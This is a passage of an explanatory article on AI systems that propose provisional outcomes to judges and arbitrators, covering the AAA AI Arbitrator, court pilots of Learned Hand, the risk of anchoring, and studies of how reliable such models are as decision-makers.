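# AI that gives judges and arbitrators a provisional vote: the proposal and the risk of anchoring

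## What is an AI's provisional vote, and why would a judge or arbitrator want one?

A provisional vote is an outcome that an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes for a legal case, with reasons, before the human judge or arbitrator decides it. The judge or arbitrator may adopt, alter or reject the proposal. Some lawyers and technologists favour this because courts are slow and disputes are expensive. Critics, including some judges, reply that a person who has read a reasoned answer can no longer approach the question fresh.

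A judge decides cases with the authority of the state, while an arbitrator is a private person whom the parties to a dispute have agreed will decide it in place of a court. One or more arbitrators make up an arbitral tribunal, and its binding decision is called an award. Judges and arbitrators usually have to give reasons for their decisions. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox AI as an Arbitrator Overcoming the Black Box Challenge* (2024) points out that the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for national arbitration statutes, requires an award to state its reasons unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A bare forecast of who will win is therefore of limited use to them. Current proposals rely on large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can read a case file and write summaries, analyses and drafts.

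### From the file to the decision

In an invented case, a factory owner sues a supplier for 900,000 in damages over a machine that arrived late and then broke down.

Court staff load the file into the system, including the claim, the defence, the contract, the emails and the experts' reports. The system extracts what each side wants, which facts they dispute, and the issues the judge has to resolve. In a supply dispute, for example, the issues might be whether the supplier breached the contract, whether the breach caused the lost sales or demand was falling anyway, and how large the loss was. The system then works through the issues, sets each side's evidence and authorities against the legal rule, and produces a proposed decision with reasons, such as that the supplier is liable and owes 700,000. The judge reads the proposal, hears the parties and decides.

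This outline leaves open some important details. The judge may read the file before or after the proposal. The proposal may go only to the judge, or also to the parties, who could then challenge its mistakes at the hearing.

### Where the vote sits among other uses of AI

Courts and tribunals can use the same software more modestly. The law firm Troutman (2026) classes summarising submissions and organising evidence as the most limited level of use in arbitration. The American judge Schlegel, in *The Order of Work*, describes a use that goes further, a memo that sets out the issues, the facts and both sides' arguments but offers no conclusion.

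A judge could also decide a case first and then have AI draft the opinion. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) gives the example of a judge who tells a staff attorney that a statute is unconstitutional, names two supporting cases and asks for an opinion that elaborates. The judge could give software the same instructions.

With a provisional vote, the software names a winner before the judge does. A further step is to let the AI decide the case, subject to human review. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal journalist Lat says he would have accepted an immediate ruling on his own traffic ticket from a "judge-bot", and he suggests a pilot in which parties consent to an AI judge and keep a right of appeal to a human one. A provisional vote has no legal effect until the judge signs it, whereas an AI ruling stands unless someone appeals.

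Real arrangements can be hard to classify as either provisional votes or reviewable decisions. Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) describes the American Arbitration Association (AAA) rules for AI-led arbitration, under which the software prepares a draft award and a human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it before signing. The draft is effectively a provisional vote. The "agentic referee" in Daily Journal's *The Agentic Referee* is closer to a system of reviewable decisions, since the judge considers only the proposed rulings that a party objects to.

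An arbitrator can also ask for a provisional vote without any formal scheme, by asking a chatbot which party has the stronger argument. Aceris Law contrasts that question with a request for authorities on limitation clauses, which resembles ordinary legal research.

### Who proposed it

Speculation about computers and legal reasoning goes back at least to the 1970s. Volokh cites a 1970 article by Buchanan and Headrick and a 1977 article in which D'Amato asked whether computers could or should replace judges. Volokh also devotes a section of his article to a narrower idea, that software recommends a result and the judge decides. He bases it on what court staff already do. Staff attorneys sometimes give judges a memo recommending a result before the judges have read the briefs, and federal magistrate judges write a "report and recommendation" for a district judge to review.

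In Volokh's first version, the software writes a separate opinion for each possible outcome and the judge adopts whichever one is persuasive, so the software casts no vote. In the second version, the software also ranks the most persuasive opinions it can write for each outcome. It proposes the outcome with the highest-ranked opinion, and the judge reviews that draft.

Volokh would test whether such software is good enough by having a panel, perhaps of retired judges, compare its work with that of human staff attorneys without knowing who wrote what. The software passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average staff attorney does. It doesn't have to be perfect, since the people it would replace also make mistakes.

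Judging the software by how well it persuades is awkward, because if it picks the proposal a judge is most likely to accept, the judge's acceptance becomes weak evidence that the proposal was right. Volokh answers a version of this objection by arguing that experienced judges know how to resist manipulation and that lawyers have no agreed measure of correctness to use instead. For disputed facts, he proposes a different test, using trial cases in which the organisers know the truth. He also treats the advisory role as a stage, and would be willing to make the software a judge if human judges almost never had to revise its drafts and the necessary constitutional changes were made.

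Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, were more worried about the consequences. They expected AI to change what lawyers and the public value in adjudication. According to the review site Jotwell, they worried that algorithms reinforce "codified justice", the routine application of standard procedures, at the expense of "equitable justice", in which a judge exercises discretion in the individual case. They considered dividing the work between human and AI adjudicators as one response, but warned that this brings its own difficulties. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, drew on both articles to describe a combined system in which an AI makes an initial assessment and a party can appeal it to a human who also has AI assistance.

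A narrower suggestion followed in criminal law. The 2022 paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* proposed giving judges a predicted sentence before they made the final decision. It also described an alternative in which the software makes no prediction and shows the judge similar past cases and their sentences.

In 2019 Volokh allowed that a program able to write a persuasive brief might never exist. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026), a Californian appellate lawyer, assumes that one does. His model is a state appeal court in Riverside that sends the parties in every appeal a tentative opinion, a proposed decision that can still change. The lawyers argue from that text a month or two later. He has heard the justices there discuss "what the tentative says" as if its author were not in the room, and he infers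 that a research attorney probably wrote most of it. He thinks replacing that attorney with software would be a small conceptual step. The court would announce that its AI had analysed the case and ask counsel what it had got wrong.

A provisional vote is easy to confuse with a related proposal in arbitration. At London International Disputes Week, an annual conference, the lawyer Patrick Pearsall proposed that both parties should have to run their case through one independent AI system before either could start an arbitration. The parties, not the tribunal, would receive a confidential, non-binding report with probabilities, and could then settle or drop the claim. Zand-Korteweg (2026), who moderated the session and works for Opus 2, a company that sells AI tools for disputes, describes the proposal in *The case for mandatory AI arbitration assessment*. Zand-Korteweg sees it as an advantage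 that the report would give the parties "something solid to anchor to", whereas critics of a provisional vote fear that it would anchor the judge or arbitrator.

### What supporters hope to gain

Supporters' first argument is workload. Ehrlich writes that courts are so overburdened that a tool which can analyse a motion in minutes is "likely irresistible". Solovey, Flanagan and Chen also think generative AI could reduce backlogs, but that it puts the legitimacy of the legal system at risk. Ehrlich sees such tools as the next stage of a long development. Congress began paying for law clerks at the US Supreme Court in 1886, clerks gradually moved from taking dictation to drafting opinions, and the profession adapted. Some courts have already gone beyond research tools. Ferrari (2026) reports that Chinese initiatives include software that generates draft judgments.

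Consistency is another attraction. Two judges can reach different results on the same facts and law, and litigants have no say in which judge hears their case. The chief executive of Learned Hand, a company that builds AI for courts, told the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, that people should get the same justice in Richmond, Virginia, as in Richmond, California. Volokh adds that judges may be prejudiced in favour of people who are good-looking or well-connected, or lawyers who gave to their election campaigns. One reply in the Daily Journal was that a lack of independent thinking is a worse problem than a lack of conformity.

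Software may also catch what a tired reader misses. Ehrlich quotes marketing claims that a Westlaw research product will find the most relevant authority that neither side cited. Volokh makes a similar point about checking whether witnesses' stories are consistent, which can mean going through many days of dull testimony. But a memo could list the overlooked case or the contradiction without including a vote.

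The argument from cost is strongest for small claims. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, observes that many lower-value construction disputes involve a lot of paperwork and cost too much to litigate fully. It imagines AI-assisted decisions as rough, interim justice that keeps a building project moving while the parties reserve full arbitration for what matters. According to Sinnott, the AAA and its international division estimate that an AI arbitrator could cut the time to resolve a dispute by 20–35% and the cost by 30–50%, though the AAA offers the service itself. Even a perfect procedure is no use to a claimant who would spend 20,000 to recover 15,000, and a modest saving could decide whether that claimant brings the claim.

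### The worry about the first view

Opponents mostly accept that courts need help, but they object to AI analyzing a case before a person does. In Schlegel's scheme, the software first checks only citations and page limits. Nothing further opens until a clerk or staff member certifies that they have considered the pleadings and completed a first analysis, and drafting tools open later, once the judge has set a direction. Thomson Reuters sells AI to courts, but its guide, *The Judges Guide to AI Adoption Without Compromising Authority*, also advises that the judge look at a case before the AI does.

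In *Invisible Judgments*, the US magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) explains why the order might matter so much. She argues that a ruling grows out of dozens of "micro-judgments", such as which filing to read first, which facts deserve attention, and which precedent is closest. Each makes some conclusions easier to reach and others harder to see. A system that goes straight from the file to a polished answer makes all of these choices at once and out of sight, which she considers far more dangerous than invented citations. Her argument also applies to summaries without a conclusion, because they too involve selection and framing, but a provisional vote also proposes an outcome.

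Ehrlich favours the idea but sees the same danger arising from time pressure, since a judge too busy to draft a tentative ruling may well be too busy to check one. He fears that human review could become perfunctory. He also fears that disuse could weaken the judge's sense of when a legally correct result is unjust, which he regards as the one thing software lacks.

The two camps are closer than they look, because some of the promised benefits depend on the influence that opponents fear. The two Richmonds would differ as much as before if every judge ignored the provisional vote, and the backlog would remain if every judge redid the whole analysis. The camps disagree about whether judges would be moved by good reasons in the proposal or simply by its having come first. Evidence on simpler tools is somewhat reassuring. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice,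 finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But most of that research concerns scores of a defendant's risk, which don't give a judge reasons for a decision as a provisional vote does.

### Anchoring, automation bias and deference

People who say that an AI "influenced" a judge may mean anchoring, automation bias or deference. Anchoring occurs when a figure or opinion seen first shifts a later judgement more than the information in it justifies. It does not require trust; Dominguez Braswell mentions research in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking other available information. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names this bias and responds by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems.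 Deference is choosing to follow a recommendation because of its source, which can be sensible, as when a generalist judge follows a specialist with a good record.

Return to the factory owner. Suppose that the judge, working alone, would have awarded 400,000. She sees the AI's figure of 700,000 and awards 520,000. Psychologists measure such a shift as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

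= (520,000 − 400,000) / (700,000 − 400,000)

= 120,000 / 300,000 = 0.4

A weight of 0 means she ignored the figure, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. She moved 40% of the way toward the figure, which is a weight of 0.4.

The judge could reach 520,000 in several ways. With anchoring, she finds the AI's reasoning poor and sets it aside, but still starts from its figure of 700,000 and works down until the sum feels reasonable. With automation bias, she adds the AI's 120,000 for lost orders to her own 400,000 without opening the sales ledger in the file, which shows that the customer had cancelled those orders before the machine broke down. With deference, she knows that the system has done well on past damages claims and deliberately gives its figure a weight of 40% and her own 60%, so the result is 0.6 × 400,000 + 0.4 × 700,000 = 520,000.

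The judge's weight on advice could also be 0.4 simply because she corrected a mistake. For example, the AI might point to a repair invoice for 120,000 that she had overlooked. She checks it, finds it genuine and adds it.

So the number measures how far the judge moved toward the AI's figure, but not why she moved. It also doesn't show whether she moved too far. If the AI's figure was more accurate than hers, 0.4 may have been too little. An average can also obscure differences between judges, since a mean of 0.4 across a hundred judges could come from forty who copied the AI and sixty who ignored it.

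A researcher has to vary the circumstances to separate the causes. If the same figure of 700,000 moves judges just as far when they believe it came from an unreliable source, deference cannot explain much of the shift. The researcher can also record whether judges opened the ledger, which bears on automation bias, and plant an error in the AI's reasons to see who checked them.

Court statistics are a poorer guide to the AI's influence. A court that counted departures from the AI's recommendation would record the judge's award of 520,000 as an override, even though the AI's figure may have raised the award by 120,000. The court also wouldn't have the 400,000 figure for comparison, because a judge who reads the provisional vote first never writes down what she would have awarded without it. The nearest substitute is to give the same file to other judges who have not seen the AI's figure.

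## Where do judges and arbitrators already receive AI drafts?

The AAA's AI Arbitrator, a service for AI-led arbitration, comes closest to giving a decision-maker a provisional vote. The AAA, a non-profit body that administers private disputes, opened the service in November 2025 with the announcement *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. Courts have moved more cautiously. Some judges have software that can write a tentative ruling, but it is often unclear whether they read the draft before or after forming their own view.

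### Inside an AI Arbitrator case

Both parties must agree to use the service, either in advance or once a dispute has arisen. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration. According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the claimant pays $2,500, which covers the administration and the human arbitrator's fee. The respondent then has ten business days to answer, and the written submissions follow at ten-day intervals. There are no witnesses, so the only evidence is what the parties upload.

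The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check and correct the summaries. According to Mondaq, the software then picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, and picks another if either party objects. Next it produces a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. The arbitrator receives this summary along with any comments from the parties.

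From this point the parties see nothing more until the final award. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) explains that the arbitrator first confirms the structure the software will follow in its legal analysis. The AAA describes the remaining steps on its page for the service, *AI Arbitrator*. The software summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the summaries. The software then analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give feedback. Finally, the software drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

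A hypothetical case shows why these intermediate steps matter. A roofer claims an unpaid final instalment, and the owner replies that the roof leaks. The software lists two issues: whether the roof was defective and what the repair will cost. The arbitrator notices that the contract bars complaints made more than 30 days after completion, and adds a third issue. Because the arbitrator intervened before the software proposed any answer, its analysis now covers a question it would otherwise have missed.

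But the analysis may reveal the outcome before the arbitrator sees the draft award. If it concludes that the owner complained on day 45, the arbitrator already knows who will win, and the draft award adds little except the figures. The arbitrator in effect receives the provisional vote in stages. None of the steps the AAA describes requires the arbitrator to write down a view of the outcome before the software offers one.

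The arbitrator may also first encounter the whole case through an AI summary. The American Arbitration Association's monthly update *AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes a new filing procedure that lets the AI organise and summarise all submissions before the arbitrator reviews them. The parties' corrections offer protection, since a party whose best argument is missing from the summary will probably complain. That protection is weaker when one side drops out. According to the same update, when a party misses a deadline or files nothing, the platform flags the gap for the arbitrator and the case continues, so only the other party has checked the summary.

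The parties also can't challenge the draft award, unlike lawyers in Ehrlich's Riverside appeal court, who can challenge a tentative opinion. If the draft misreads the 30-day clause, the arbitrator has to notice the mistake without help from the lawyers who know the contract best.

Much therefore depends on the arbitrator's review. The AAA, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, calls the software's output a "recommended award" and says a trained arbitrator validates every output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. Mondaq pointed out that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must go into the submissions. One arbitrator might reread the entire file, while another might read only the draft and look for obvious mistakes. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators could gradually become reviewers of the software's output instead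 of independent adjudicators. She adds that parties to large disputes may keep paying for full human deliberation while small claims go to the software.

### What the AAA has and has not published

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. Consent is hard to get during a dispute, and a party that expects to lose has little reason to choose a faster procedure. The AAA has since opened the service to commercial cases. It doesn't report on its page how many cases have been completed or how often arbitrators changed a draft.

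The law firm Travers Smith observed that parties would want to know whether arbitrators had confirmed or overturned the AI's decisions. The rate of confirmation would be hard to interpret, though. If arbitrators left 95 of 100 drafts unchanged, the drafts might have been good or the arbitrators might have been in a hurry. A log of what each arbitrator opened and changed, and at which stage, would be more informative.

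The AAA estimates that its service costs 35–45% less and resolves disputes 20–25% faster than its traditional documents-only arbitrations. These figures seem to come from testing. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) had already reported the 20–25% figure from trials in February, before the service issued its first award.

The AAA has also given a projection in days, which Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) repeats. A typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. Comparing the short ends of the two ranges and then the long ends gives

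(60 − 30) / 60 = 50%

(75 − 45) / 75 = 40%

which is about twice the saving that the AAA claims elsewhere. Nothing sinister follows from that, since a projection and a trial can easily differ. But it is a reason to treat both as rough until the AAA reports times from finished cases. And neither figure bears on whether the awards are right.

Akin Gump reports that the AAA developed the tool with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, with examples labelled by experts. As the tool moves into commercial cases, it is unclear whether reasoning learned from disputes about delay and defective work will carry over to other contracts. The AAA told Bloomberg Government that it expected to expand further, into areas such as consumer and employment law, where the facts often depend less on documents and more on who said what to whom.

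In March 2026 the AAA added a companion product, the Resolution Simulator. According to the American Arbitration Association (2026), it uses the same reasoning to give a single party a simulated decision, without involving the arbitrator. The product resembles Pearsall's idea of an AI assessment before arbitration, but it is voluntary and uses only that party's submissions. The AAA's competitor JAMS has not gone nearly as far. Bloomberg Government mentions its AI transcription service and its guidelines for disputes about AI systems.

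### Learned Hand in California and Michigan

In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, one of the largest trial courts in the United States, began a pilot that gives about half a dozen civil judges access to the AI software Learned Hand. The Los Angeles Times article *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports that the software can condense hundreds of pages of motions, learn a judge's style from writing samples, and draft a tentative ruling. The judges mostly use it for civil motions such as requests for summary judgment, in which a party asks the court to decide without a trial. The court requires them to review and edit a draft before adopting it, but doesn't require them to tell the parties that they used the software.

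The news organisation CalMatters reported in May 2026 that Learned Hand runs on a combination of language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its maker has added a checking process, Deep Verify, that compares each sentence of a draft with the sources it cites, and the judge can open those sources through links. This addresses the problem of invented citations, which has embarrassed courts more than any other failure and led two federal judges to remove such citations from their own rulings in 2025. It gives judges less protection against a draft that cites only genuine sources but decides for the wrong side.

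The contract is worth about $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Under it, the court could also try the software on criminal motions to suppress evidence and on requests for relief after a conviction, although it isn't using the software in criminal courts now. One judge told CalMatters that two senior colleagues had said at a luncheon that the tool might one day draft tentative decisions on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was tainted by racial bias. The court's executive officer and Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, both denied any such plan, but a court spokesperson confirmed that the contract would permit that use.

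It is unclear at what stage Los Angeles judges see AI drafts. The duty to review and edit suggests that judges are adopting AI-drafted rulings in live cases. Yet a spokesperson told CalMatters that the court was testing the software outside live cases, on motions it had already decided, and was months or even years from using such a tool in practice. The contract does allow live testing. Samantha Jessner, one of the judges in the pilot, has said that she asks the software research questions and has it help with drafting once she has decided. These accounts could all be true of different judges or different functions. Neither the Los Angeles court nor its counterpart in Riverside would say whether litigants know that the software is being tried on their cases.

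If the tests do use decided motions, they could be very informative, because the court would have both a ruling that a judge reached without the software and a draft that the software produced independently. The court could count how often the two disagree and ask another judge, who doesn't know which is which, to say which is better. But officials would not tell CalMatters in detail how they will decide whether to expand the tool's use, and by May 2026 the company had not published the results of its own tests for bias and accuracy. Klapper responds to worries about bias by saying that a machine, unlike a human, can at least be tested, which is a good argument for publishing the tests.

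The best-known objection to the pilot came from Nathan Hochman, the district attorney of Los Angeles County. He accepts that AI could save judges time on repetitive work, including summary judgment motions that cite the same cases again and again, but he finds the draft ruling "problematic". He told the Los Angeles Times that when a clerk proposes a result before the judge has taken a position, it "greatly influences what the judge's position should be", and he expects an AI tentative ruling to have the same effect. A judge outside the pilot, speaking anonymously, agreed, and said that even a judge who rejects the AI's tentative ruling may keep using it as a reference point.

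Hochman's objection applies to clerks as much as to software. The court's spokesman, Rob Oftring, used the same comparison to defend the pilot. He said research attorneys and law clerks have long summarised, analysed and drafted for judges, and nobody thinks they have taken over the judges' decisions. If Hochman is right about clerks, judges have been open to this influence for generations, and the pilot extends an old problem to more cases. However, judges can ask clerks how they reached their views. They also learn over a year or two which clerks to trust on what, while the six judges using the new tool have no such history with it.

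Riverside County's trial court, not the appeal court in Ehrlich's article, has a much smaller arrangement, a $10,000 agreement to test the same software, Learned Hand. The court's civil and probate attorneys use it mainly to draft research memos that help the judges reach their decisions. An attorney reads the software's text before the judge does, so its framing may sway the attorney and then reach the judge as a colleague's considered opinion.

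The Los Angeles Times, citing a court spokesman, reports that the Michigan Supreme Court has used Learned Hand since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases. The spokesman did not describe the output, so it is unclear whether the software recommends granting or refusing an application or only summarises it. This use is in some ways more serious than the Los Angeles one, because a refusal of permission usually ends the case, while a litigant who loses a tentative ruling can still argue at the hearing. The company says courts in ten states use its product.

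### Federal judges who decide first

Most judges who use AI do so outside any pilot. Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, reports on a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges. More than 60% had used at least one of a set of popular AI tools in their judicial work, and about 22%, or some 25 judges, used AI daily or weekly. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the 22% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Wu gives no response rate, and judges who are curious about AI may have been more likely to answer. The 60% also includes every kind of use, from asking a chatbot once for a list of cases to asking it daily who should win.

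Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, has described how he uses AI. Before a hearing, he gives the filings to an AI tool and gets back a chronology and a list of the claims, work that would take a law clerk up to an hour. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. He sometimes has AI draft the ruling, but only after he has decided, and only in areas of law that he knows well.

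Jessner and Christopher Patterson, the chief judge of a Florida circuit court, both told Wu that they decide the result themselves and then use AI to write a first draft that they can edit. By their account, AI plays no part in the decision. But a judge may find on reading the draft that the reasons don't hold together, and it takes some honesty to reopen a decision when a fluent draft already supports it.

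The rule of deciding first covers the ruling but not everything that leads up to it. Rodriguez gives the example of an age discrimination case in which he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. This is an efficient way to start on a pile of deposition transcripts, but it gives him a list of the worst things the employer's managers said and, unless he asks a second question, no list of the times they treated older staff well. Patterson's court goes further and asks its tool to analyse the law in a set of pleadings. He says the output indicates whether a point is "supported good law" or not. A judge who sees that output before deciding has received a provisional vote on one legal issue, even if the tool never names a winner.

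These are also the judges' own accounts, and a judge who reads an AI analysis before deciding may sincerely report having decided first and drafted later. To check, a researcher would need a dated note of the judge's view, written before the first use of the tool. No one in Wu's report mentions keeping one.

### England, China and Brazil

The British government has tried to avoid giving judges AI drafts at all. In June 2026 it announced that judges in the Crown Court, which hears the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, would test AI assistants. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the tools will summarise documents, analyse case material, research precedents, manage case files and identify cases that are ready for trial. Officials call them digital paralegals, and the Ministry of Justice says that AI will play no role in judicial decisions. If the pilot keeps to that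 description, no judge will receive a provisional vote. A mistake about whether a case is ready could delay a defendant's trial, but it wouldn't suggest a verdict. The vaguest of the listed tasks is analysing case material, which could mean anything from indexing exhibits to giving an opinion on the strength of the prosecution's evidence.

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes China, by contrast, as having a Same Type Case Reference system, which relies on software that finds similar past cases, analyses them and drafts judgments. A draft judgment has to say who wins, so it is in effect a provisional vote, and this one starts from what other judges did. Suppose that in nineteen similar cases the buyer lost because he had signed for the goods, but in the twentieth somebody forged the signature. A draft that follows the nineteen will be well supported but wrong, and the judge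 has to notice that the forgery makes this case different. Elsewhere, the article classes modelling decisions on similar rulings as a high-risk application, because it comes close to the core of judging.

The article's account of China draws on public documents and secondary literature, so it is a better guide to what the courts have built than to how a judge in a busy district court treats an AI draft. Ferrari, one of its authors, is a federal judge in Brazil and has first-hand knowledge of the courts there. Brazilian courts are building their own generative AI systems, including ASSIS, an assistant that the state court of Rio de Janeiro developed to help judges with particular tasks.

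The Brazilian figures also show what human review is up against. The country had about 83.8 million pending cases in 2023, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or roughly 8.6 final rulings every working day. In an eight-hour day that leaves

480 minutes / 8.6 rulings ≈ 56 minutes per ruling

for reading the file, deciding and writing, before the judge has dealt with a single interim order. A good draft could save much of the writing time. But Ferrari and her co-authors also cite an account of judges spending hours on electronic files that run to hundreds of pages, and a judge with under an hour can't do that and check the draft as well. A rule that the judge must review every draft means something different in Rio than it does in a Los Angeles pilot with six judges.

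The table compares the American and English arrangements.

| System | What the human receives | When | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator (AAA) | Case summary, issue analysis, draft award | In stages, before the arbitrator decides | Arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues the award; parties check the summaries only |
| Learned Hand, Los Angeles | Summaries, research, draft tentative rulings | Accounts differ: in live cases, after the judge decides, or in tests on decided motions | Judge must review and edit before adopting a draft |
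| Learned Hand, Riverside | Research memo that an attorney drafts with the software | Before the judge decides | Attorney works on the memo; judge decides |
| Learned Hand, Michigan Supreme Court | Help in reviewing applications for permission to appeal | While the court considers the application | Not stated by the court's spokesman |
| Judge Rodriguez's own practice | Chronology, questions, weak points; sometimes a draft ruling | Preparation before the hearing, draft after the decision | Judge does his own preparation and decides before drafting |
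| English Crown Court trial | Summaries, research, cases ready for trial | During preparation | Ministry rules out any role in decisions |

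## How reliable is an AI's provisional vote, and how much weight does it deserve?

Nobody can check a provisional vote against an agreed answer, because good judges disagree about the cases that most need a judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, define a hard legal question as one on which competent experts are likely to differ, and they find such questions by looking for appeals with a dissenting opinion. If two appeal judges vote for the landlord and one for the tenant, a model that votes for the tenant disagrees with the majority, but that doesn't prove it wrong. Asking practising lawyers helps little because, as *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out, each of them may also give a different answer.

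Researchers therefore test what they can measure, such as whether a model agrees with a group of judges, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, and whether its answer changes when they alter a fact that ought not to matter. These tests can expose a bad model, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. Software that found for the supplier in every case would pass the last two tests, because its answer would stay the same even if researchers added sympathetic details about the buyer.

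Some legal tasks do have accepted answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models of that year on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice section, where the examiners expected more than 90%. GPT-4.1 reached 88.4% when it could look up legal texts. It also picked out dates, parties and procedural steps with over 97% accuracy. But when the models had to write a ruling, GPT-4.1 did best with only 37 marks out of 100, and the judges who marked the rulings found "cardinal errors" of legal logic. These scores are now out of date, but the combination of accurate details and faulty reasoning is still a risk, because a judge who finds the dates and parties in a draft correct may start to trust the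 analysis too.

### Agreement with judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave the defendants in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. Since nobody knew the correct sentences, the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and every model's sentences were closer to the benchmark than the judges' were. The researchers conclude that a properly prompted model can sentence more accurately than human judges.

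That conclusion needs the average to be close to the right sentence. Suppose three judges give 4, 6 and 8 years. Their average is 6, and their typical distance from it is

(2 + 0 + 2) / 3 ≈ 1.3 years

A model that gives 7 years is only 1 year from the average, so it beats them. But if the right sentence was 4 years, the model is 3 years out, while the judges are out by

(0 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 2 years

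on average. If judges as a group are too harsh, a model that imitates the group will be too harsh as well, and this test will reward it. What the Haifa result does support is the argument from consistency. An unusually severe judge who moved toward such a model's figure would probably also move toward her colleagues.

### Precedent and sympathy

The best-known test of a model as a judge measures what influences its decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to repeat an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The subjects decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied how sympathetically the papers portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, which produced four versions of the appeal. A judge who applied only the law would be influenced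 by the precedent but not by how the defendant was portrayed.

Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. According to Tech.co's *Study*, GPT-4o followed precedent in more than 90% of its decisions and the students in 85%. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, or told it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

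It is hard to say whether the judges or the AI did better. According to a Washington Post article that the university reproduces in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom, calling it a strength that judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, single out that passage. This freedom looks less wise when a defendant loses because the judge finds him unpleasant. The sample of judges is also small, with 31 spread over four versions, or about eight per version.

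*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), a later study with far more data, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the particular case. The models mostly considered only the one their instructions named, ignoring justice when told to follow the law and the rules when told to do justice. Prompts about sympathy, or about predicting real judges, reduced this tendency slightly, though by more than Posner and Saran had managed. So where a rule and fairness conflict, the provisional vote may depend on a sentence in the system's instructions that neither the judge nor the parties have read.

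The same rigidity is useful where a rule settles the matter. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described an experiment on choice of law, the rules that determine which state's or country's law governs a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules without a mistake. Posner also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, so a judge persuaded by one of the reasons in a draft can't assume that the model would have voted differently without it.

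### Asking the same question again

A vote deserves little weight if asking the model again would have reversed it. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from real two-party cases, each giving the facts and the competing arguments and asking who should win. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each question several times, with the setting that controls randomness set to zero. All three models sometimes named different winners when asked the same question again.

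Katz and Zamir, by contrast, found far less random variation in models than in people. The two results are compatible because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose hard questions and compared each model with itself, whereas Katz and Zamir compared models with a varied group of humans. A model can give inconsistent answers on a close appeal and still vary less than thirty judges differ from one another.

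Newer models seem steadier. When Suttle and Lillis gave late-2025 models the facts and the legal issue from cases of this kind, without any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time and GPT-5.1 93%. For some small models, the figure was little more than 70%. The answers became unstable again when the arguments were included, as they are in real case files.

### When one side has the better advocate

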